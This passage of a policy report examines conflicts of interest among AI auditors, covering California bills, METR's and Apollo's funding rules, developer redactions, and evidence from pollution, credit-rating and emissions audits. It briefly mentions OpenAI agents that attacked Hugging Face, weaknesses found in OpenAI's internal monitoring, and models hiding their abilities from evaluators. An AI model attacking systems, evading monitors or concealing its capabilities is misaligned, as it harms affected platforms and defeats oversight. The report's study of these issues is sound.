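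The ban on self-review may also be hard to apply. AB 1405 requires auditors, where appropriate, to describe how to fix each fault they find. If the developer adopts Northgate's suggestion, Northgate may have to judge the result at the next audit. The agency could reasonably decide that a short recommendation isn't "material" design, but a detailed blueprint might be. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, avoids this problem by forbidding them to recommend specific solutions.

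SB 813's designation criteria focus on payment and control. According to the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept payment from the auditee at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on the auditee or its affiliates, and the auditee must not control its conclusions.

Neither law explicitly mentions free credits or continued access. An auditor that relies on the developer's credits to run its tests arguably has an operational dependence. But every auditor of unreleased models also relies on the developer for access, so if the agency read the phrase that broadly, it would disqualify them all. The laws also don't limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client.

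### Stricter recommendations on equity and revenue

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Other members of the audit team could hold shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts. A recent employee of the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could then lead in name only while a subcontractor did the real work.

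Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other fields often cap this share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If all clients paid equal fees, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Even if Northgate audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, each would supply about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI might need a higher limit, though auditors could also stay below the usual limits by taking on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work.

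The table compares the three sets of rules. "General test" means a rule covers the conflict only through a broad clause about independence or conflicts of interest.

| Form of conflict | AB 1405 | SB 813 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the auditee | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates | No material dependence on one client |
| Fee tied to the result | General test | Barred | Barred |
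| Other services | General test | General test | Strict separation from audits |
| Reviewing one's own work | Barred | General test | Partly covered by that separation |
| Equity | General test | General test | None held directly by lead auditors; others disclose |
| Past employment | 12-month gap for some staff | General test | Cooling-off period |
| Hoped-for employment | No job talks during the audit | General test | Cooling-off period |
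| Free credits | General test | Unclear | Disclosure of financial ties |
| Dependence on access | General test | Unclear | Standard contract terms |

### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have also written their own rules. METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and includes the principle that payment should not depend on results.

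A duty to disclose potential conflicts can cover conflicts that the California laws don't name, such as free credits, but it doesn't remove them. If Northgate discloses that 60% of its revenue comes from the developer it is auditing, a hospital group still can't tell how much milder that makes Northgate's report.

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories want AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent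 reviews* adds that the signatories want protection from retaliation.

These conditions deal with access more directly than the California laws do. A company gains less by excluding one critic if several other groups can see the same evidence. The reported terms are less specific about money and jobs, since "mitigate" could mean anything from selling shares to disclosing a conflict in a footnote. The letter also has no legal force.

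### Independence rules elsewhere

The FRONTIER Act's test is independence from the whole AI industry. Read strictly, it might exclude an evaluator that receives free credits from several developers, even if the evaluator accepts no fees. The EU's ban on consultancy by notified bodies addresses conflicts from selling other services and much of the risk that a body will review its own work, but it lets the developer pay for the assessment.

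### How METR and Apollo handle payment

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on fees. METR refuses money from AI companies and, according to its website, can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its earlier policy was less strict. Barnes explained that METR was then open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

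Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries, and Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organisation take no part in evaluating it.

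Apollo's policy would fit SB 813's payment rule well. METR's policy removes more of the financial pressure, but METR still needs developers to give it access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Free resources from the company being audited can create a conflict of interest even when the auditor takes no fee. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits.

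That sum is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR had just raised, so the credits would fall well under a 10% limit on revenue from one client. METR also used up the credits on the investigation and could not keep them as profit. They still created a conflict of interest, though probably a small one. A larger concern, as TNW pointed out, was that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, paid for the investigation's computing and supplied the model that did much of the reading.

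OpenAI also influenced the investigation in ways unrelated to money. It chose which dates the investigation covered, and the investigators did not examine how OpenAI was handling the incident or planned to prevent another. It could redact any non-public information except a high-level account of the terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

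METR acknowledged that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said these concerns had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but it stood by its findings. It also said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

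This admission shows that an auditor that refuses fees can still write with the auditee's reaction in mind, though it doesn't show that any finding was wrong. METR deserves credit for publishing it. OpenAI became more open during the investigation. It had planned two days of on-site work, but invited the investigators back twice and supplied fuller records after they reported gaps.

METR's reviews of several companies' internal risks raised a similar problem. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its reliance on relationships with companies affected how it designed the process, including its decision to offer a "silent exit option". If a company can withdraw without readers finding out, the published results may look better than the full set would have.

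### Anthropic's redactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was deeper and more critical. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so an unfavourable report could have harmed it seriously.

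Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, according to a METR statement that uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026) reproduces in German. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

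Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

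Anthropic had a serious reason for secrecy and did not suppress the unwelcome conclusion, but as the company under review, it decided which evidence outsiders could see. A reader can't tell whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence, and METR said that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. SB 813's requirement that an auditee not control an IVO's conclusions might not prevent this, because Anthropic controlled the evidence in the report, not its conclusions.

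Evaluators and AI companies have been negotiating over the right to publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed independent reports the month before. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

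One proposal in those talks could create a new conflict of interest. To protect trade secrets, evaluators embedded at one company might have to stop working at others during the same period. If the rule covered whole auditing firms instead of individual evaluators, a small firm could end up with a single client.

### OpenAI's dismissals

An auditor also depends on the developer's staff to answer questions candidly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to evaluators and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones.

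OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. It disputed Balesni's description and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

The public record doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Both accounts could be partly true if the employees gave evaluators information that company policy didn't allow them to share. A developer has good reason to control the release of secrets, but staff who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

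Northgate could have no financial ties to a developer and still receive only cautious answers from the developer's staff, so rules on auditors' conflicts of interest don't solve this problem. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees from retaliation, but not the audited company's. An auditor can reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before the audit begins, on which staff may speak to it and what they may disclose.

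### Whether dependence on access is worse than dependence on fees

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The argument that access is the more serious problem has five premises:

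1. A thorough audit of a frontier developer requires models, records and staff that only the developer can make available.
2. The developer can refuse or end this access without giving a reason.
3. An auditor can replace a lost fee with money from donors or other clients, but nobody else can give it access to that developer.
4. An auditor can refuse fees and still do the audit, but it can't do the audit without access.
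5. A fee leaves a record that a list keeper can inspect, whereas an auditor can soften a report to protect its access without leaving any evidence.

If all five hold, dependence on access is harder to remove and detect than dependence on fees, and it may distort audits even after fees are gone.

The first premise is true of deep audits like METR's study of Anthropic, though outsiders can learn a lot by testing public models. The second premise is true while audits are voluntary. A law can force a developer to admit an auditor, as Illinois's will from 2028. But if the developer can still choose which one, an auditor has to worry that a harsh report will lead the developer to choose a rival.

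The third premise fits METR, which has many donors, better than Northgate. If Northgate lost a client that supplied 60% of its revenue, it might close before it found another. For a firm like that, fees could create as serious a conflict of interest as access does.

The fourth premise is the strongest because it explains why refusing payment did not free METR from the pressure it described in the Hugging Face report. The fifth premise is mostly true. METR's admission left a record, but METR volunteered it, and an auditor that wanted to hide the same pressure could have said nothing.

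The argument gives list keepers good reason not to assume that an unpaid auditor is independent. But a paid auditor of a frontier developer needs access too, and its fee gives it a second reason to please the developer.

#### Reputation and the right to publish

Defenders of the current arrangements can reply that concern for reputation restrains both developers and auditors. A developer hires an outside auditor partly to convince others, and a report from an auditor known for flattery won't do that. A developer that shuts out a respected critic also raises suspicion that it has something to hide.

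METR's experience supports this reply. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the overall argument and the use of a staff survey. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access from August. OpenAI also continued to give METR access after the Hugging Face report. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses.

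But these cases involve one unusually well-known evaluator in a year when AI companies were under heavy political pressure to accept outside scrutiny. McCandlish also said that the process leading to the November report began "earlier in the year", so Anthropic may have planned the deeper access before METR's criticism in May. The sequence shows that an evaluator can keep its access after criticizing a developer, but it doesn't rule out that developers penalize criticism. The public would be much less likely to learn of cases in which an evaluator softened a report or a developer quietly stopped inviting an evaluator.

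Publication rights help because a developer can't pass off a heavily edited report as complete if the auditor is allowed to disclose the redactions. They work best when the auditor can also say how much its conclusions depend on the missing evidence, as METR did. But an auditor must negotiate these rights with the developer it will assess. Northgate would have little bargaining power and no reputation for the developer to fear. Under Anthropic's policy of reserving approval over new evaluators' reports, it would also have the least freedom to publish at the stage when it most needed that freedom.

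## Evidence on auditors paid by the firms they assess

Researchers need an independent measurement of what auditors assessed to find out how often auditors paid by their clients bias reports in the clients' favor. They have obtained such measurements for factory pollution and car exhaust and, less directly, for corporate debt, where they can check whether borrowers repaid.

### The Gujarat experiment

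The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The private auditors in the study visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

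The formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

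The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. The study calls these visits back-checks.
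- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. They reported 73% of plants just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), while the back-checks found 19% in that range.

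The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings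 reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Why the experiment can't isolate payment

The researchers introduced the first three parts together and paid every auditor in the new system for accuracy in the second year. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole package. The 473 plants were too few to test each part separately.

The parts probably also depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of testing.

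In the study by Duflo and colleagues, nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and new systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The new system therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. Reported pollution at those plants also jumped when accuracy pay began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants that still paid them directly. The researchers call this last finding tentative, but it suggests that checks can help without a change in who pays.

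The experiment shows that the terms of an audit can make the same auditor more or less honest, but it does not show that payment by the client was the main cause of the false reports. A list keeper that adopted only the central fund would rely on a measure that nobody has tested on its own.

### What happened when a rating agency began charging issuers

A change in the credit-rating business comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

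In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to save an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, such as for bonds likely to bring it higher fees.

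This was one change at one agency, and it wasn't randomly assigned. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same period differently. It found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than agencies paid by investors, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. It attributes this to contracts with issuers, which help agencies get information that isn't public. If so, some of S&P's increases corrected ratings that had been too low.

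Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about a company and still favour it. For AI auditors, though, the benefit described in the 2014 paper would come from access, which a developer can grant without paying a fee, as in METR's work.

Charging the users of a rating, rather than the rated firm, can also create conflicts of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favour their clients' existing positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Similarly, a hospital group that had already bought an AI system might prefer a favourable audit, even if it paid the auditor itself.

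### Whether competition makes raters lenient

Clients have more power over an auditor when they can easily find another. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third rating agency, Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries.

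Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative about bond prices. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

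Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable by reducing the future profits an agency could expect from it. They doubt that companies were shopping for the best rating, because S&P and Moody's rated almost all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. If they are right, competition can make ratings less reliable even when clients can't hide a low one.

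Researchers disagree about whether competition between rating agencies raises ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. An earlier study by Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, concluded that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at S&P and Moody's. It covered 1997 to 2002, before most of Fitch's growth. In contrast, HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) reports that S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to those elsewhere after a Japanese rival gained official US recognition and weakened S&P's position in Japan.

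The effect of competition also varies between industries. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that it improved stock analysts' work. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and mistakes in the forecasts soon become obvious. AI audits are more like bond ratings than stock forecasts, because the assessed company often pays and a serious error may not become apparent for years.

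### Vehicle inspections and factory audits

Drivers in many places must have a garage test their car's emissions. Most want a pass more than an accurate result, since other people breathe most of the exhaust. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) reports that private inspectors' actions in California cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. The comparison was with roadside tests by state officials, adjusted for differences between the cars. The garages did this even though they could earn money by repairing cars that failed.

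Repeat business helps explain why garages are lenient when they inspect cars. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. New-car dealers were no more lenient than the state when a warranty covered the repairs, so that a failure cost the driver little. Chain stores were also stricter than independent garages.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests in New York State. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, equivalent to passing about one in 100 of the cars that should fail. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, showed no such increase.

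The effect is much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may operate in each local market. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that a competitor's arrival raised pass rates at existing companies by nearly ten percentage points. Emissions tests accounted for about five of those points, which cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for being easy. Pollution monitors in the affected markets then recorded about 20% more fine-particle pollution.

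The increase was largest when a monopoly gained its first competitor. Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effects in the United States, because most New York and California garages already had rivals and were already lenient. They recommend giving each local market to a single company or, failing that, assigning drivers to stations.

The Chilean pattern is a problem for Fathom's argument that a competitive market of verifiers would keep AI companies safe. If it held under the FRONTIER Act, adding a second licensed verifier could encourage leniency more than adding a tenth. But an AI developer may hire a respected auditor to reassure customers, whereas a driver gains nothing from a garage's reputation for strictness. The developer's position is closer to the driver's when the law requires an audit and the developer mainly needs to pass.

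Stricter standards don't help much if inspectors can manipulate the test. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Factory audits, which large brands use to check working conditions at their suppliers, offer more direct evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) examined nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before or had less training or experience. These are correlations, so better-run factories might have been more willing to pay, and repeat visits might have found fewer violations because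 the factories had fixed the earlier ones. Still, the result on payment agrees with the evidence from S&P.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old market, but this incentive evidently wasn't enough to keep most other auditors honest.

### Shopping for a verdict

A developer can get a misleading pass without corrupting anyone. Suppose its system should fail, but each of five honest auditors has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. The developer hires them one at a time, keeps any failures secret and stops at the first pass. The chance that it gets one is:

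1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

As with repeated inspections, this assumes the auditors make mistakes independently. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would stay at 10%. If their methods were partly similar, it would be between 10% and the figure for independent mistakes.

The table shows the chance that a system should have failed when a customer knows only that it passed. This assumes that half of all systems should fail and that each auditor has a 90% chance of passing a sound one.

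| What happened | Chance that the system should have failed |
|---|---|
| The developer hired one auditor, which passed it | 10% |
| The developer tried up to five and hid any failures | 29% |
| It disclosed one failure, then a pass | 50% |
| It disclosed two failures, then a pass | 90% |
| It disclosed four failures, then a pass | 99.9% |

If developers had to disclose every engagement, a bad system could still eventually pass, but the customer would also see its failures. The chance of a bad system showing a pass and no failures would drop from 41% to 10%. A sound system that failed by bad luck could recover, since two more passes would bring the customer's doubt back down to 10%.

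The rule would have to apply as soon as the contract is signed. Otherwise, a developer could cancel an audit that was going badly, and METR has already offered companies a "silent exit option". The disclosure should also identify the version of the system, so that readers can tell whether a developer fixed a fault before trying again or only changed auditors. California's AB 1405 does not require either step.

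Disclosure does less to stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor from the start. In California, more than 90% of cars that failed inspection went back to the same garage for the retest, usually on the same day, but drivers responded to strict garages by going elsewhere for their next regular inspection.

An auditor that passed half of the systems it should fail could still have a clean record. On the same assumptions, 36% of the systems it passed should have failed, a higher share than when developers secretly shop among five careful auditors. A list keeper could look for such an auditor by comparing pass rates, after allowing for differences between clients. Publishing the rates would warn customers, but it would also show developers where to get an easy pass. California's regulators did not publish individual garages' failure rates.

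### Can anyone back-check a model evaluation?

In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney with the same equipment, but a factory's emissions change from day to day. Repeating a model evaluation is easier in some ways, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of the model and a second evaluator can run the same tasks with the same settings and tools.

The results will still vary, because models don't always answer the same way and evaluators may sample different tasks. Suppose a model completes 30% of hacking tasks on average and two evaluators each give it 200 independent tasks. Their scores will differ by no more than about nine percentage points 95% of the time. If an auditor reported 30%, a back-check result of 35% would therefore be no sign of dishonesty, but a result of 50% would need an explanation.

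If a back-checker gets the same score as the auditor, this shows that the auditor ran the test and reported it correctly, but not that the test could detect a model hiding its abilities. Back-checkers would need some freedom to use different methods, and any formula that pays auditors for accuracy would have to allow for the differences in results. Under the formula used in Gujarat, an auditor who found a real danger that the back-checker missed would be rated inaccurate and could earn less.

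Much of an AI audit relies on judgment rather than test scores. An auditor may have to decide from interviews and confidential records whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A second team could review the same evidence, but any disagreement might reflect an honest difference of opinion. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant.

Back-checkers also need to be independent and to have access to the audited firm. The colleges in Gujarat never audited the private auditors' clients, so they weren't competing for the same work, and they arrived unannounced with the regulator's backing. There are so few AI auditing organisations that a back-checker might be the auditor's rival or hope to work for the same developer. The developer would also have to give access to its systems a second time. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order repeat assessments,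 but no one has that power when audits are voluntary.

Accurate audit reports alone may not make AI safer. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when the regulator was likely to see their true readings and punish them. A developer that faces no penalty and can keep the report private has less reason to act on it.

### An experiment on AI auditors

The AI counterpart of the Gujarat study would probably have to use ordinary products, such as customer-service or medical chatbots, because there are too few frontier developers to divide into groups. Researchers could recruit companies that need an audit to win a contract, so that a failure would cost them something. They would then assign each company at random to one of four groups:

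| | No announced back-checks | Announced back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Company chooses and pays the auditor** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Central body assigns and pays the auditor** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

At the end, a separate team would repeat a sample of the tests in all four groups, including those whose auditors weren't expecting it. The researchers could then measure the effect of back-checks separately from the effect of no longer having the company choose and pay its auditor. Some auditors should work in several groups so that the researchers could compare the same auditor under different terms.

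The number of companies needed depends on the size of the effect. If the new terms cut false passes from 29% to 5%, as Gujarat's full package did for pollution readings, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 35 systems per group that should fail. If one part of the package alone cut false passes only to 20%, each group would need about 350 such systems.

The researchers could also plant known faults in the copies they gave to auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012), in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Planted faults would show when auditors missed problems that a repeat test might also miss, but this method would measure auditors' resistance to pressure only if the company still had a real stake in the verdict.

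## Ways to pay and choose auditors without the audited firm's control

A developer that hires its own auditor can normally choose the auditor, negotiate the fee, and end the engagement or decline to renew it. It may reject an auditor for being strict before the audit begins, or negotiate a fee too low for the audit to find much. The power to end the engagement matters most when the auditor has already found a serious problem.

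The plants in the Gujarat experiment lost all three powers at once. Most proposals for AI auditors would remove only some of them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who sets the fee | Who can end the engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market payment with disclosure | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer |
| Required rotation | Developer, but not the same firm indefinitely | Developer and auditor | Developer, until the maximum term runs out |
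| Limit on revenue from one client | Developer | Developer and auditor, within the limit | Developer, though the auditor loses less |
| Pooled fund that hires auditors | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Assignment by a public body | Public body | Developer and auditor, unless the body fixes it | Developer, unless the law forbids it |
| Payment by an insurer or buyer | Insurer or buyer | Insurer or buyer | Insurer or buyer |
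| Donations or state grants | Auditor and developer, by agreement | Nobody, since the developer pays no fee | Developer, by withdrawing access |

None of these arrangements makes a developer open its systems. That takes a contract or a law.

### Market payment, rotation and revenue limits

The mildest reform lets developers hire their auditors but requires disclosure and bans fees that depend on the result, as SB 813 does for California's designated verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for governing frontier AI would also have developers hire their own auditors. Fathom considers this the weakest separation of builder and tester among the main proposals. This approach can be adopted quickly because it needs no new institution. But even with a fixed fee, an auditor may want to please the developer that decides whether to hire it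 again.

Disclosure would be more useful if it covered auditor dismissals. A US-listed company that changes its financial auditor must report the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could still dismiss its auditor, but customers would learn of the dismissal and whether the auditor disputed the developer's account of it.

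Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. Listed companies in the United Kingdom must put their audits out to tender at least every 10 years and change firms at least every 20. An auditor that has to leave soon has less future income from that client to protect. But the client chooses the successor, and other potential clients can see how accommodating the outgoing auditor was. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors there still misreported pollution on a large scale.

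A fixed term of two or three years that the developer can't cut short would be reasonable for AI auditors. It would remove both the threat of dismissal and the hope of a permanent contract. Ten years would be far too long, given how fast models and companies change, but with a very short term, auditors would spend much of each audit learning how the company works. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic for one assessment.

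Limiting an auditor's revenue from any one client leaves all three powers in place. It only makes their use less of a threat to the auditor, since Northgate could survive losing a client that supplied 15% of its income.

### A pooled fund fed by a levy

Under a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and the fund pays the auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a version in which the fund also selects the auditors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. These companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year at the time, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large listed companies pay for financial audits.

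The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would then run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources. The nonprofit would set entry requirements for auditors, such as a track record in red teaming and good internal security, and rotate auditors between companies. Auditors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

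Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool the money for evaluators. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends that governments either fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Anthropic currently pays Faculty directly, so either arrangement would change the company's own practice.

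If a pooled fund only reimburses whichever auditor a developer picks, the developer can still choose a lenient one and later replace it. Koivula and Tlaie avoid this by having the fund both select and pay the auditor. Anthropic treats pooled funding and auditor assignment as separate options, so a government could adopt either or both.

Contributors to a voluntary fund can also leave. Five companies that all wanted cheap audits could also press the fund to keep fees low. A compulsory levy with a rate fixed in law would prevent companies from leaving and reduce their pressure on fees. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, although it uses the money to inspect auditors, not to hire them.

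### Assignment by a public body

According to CalMatters, California's November 2026 report on AI safety suggests that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. Under the report's proposals, the state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence or expertise. In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

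The same report proposes funding CalCompute, a public cloud computing initiative, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This implies that the companies would keep paying their auditors. If officials assigned the auditors, a developer would lose the power to choose one but might still be able to negotiate the fee or dismiss the auditor. The surcharge would also be higher for a thorough audit than for a superficial one, a drawback that a levy on capital spending would avoid.

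California has not adopted any of this. State legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his pledge, as CalMatters reports it, doesn't include assigning auditors.

In a memo of 28 September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them. This would close the gap in California's idea, since the body that picked Northgate would also pay it. But Northgate would then depend on a single organisation for its accreditation, income and clients.

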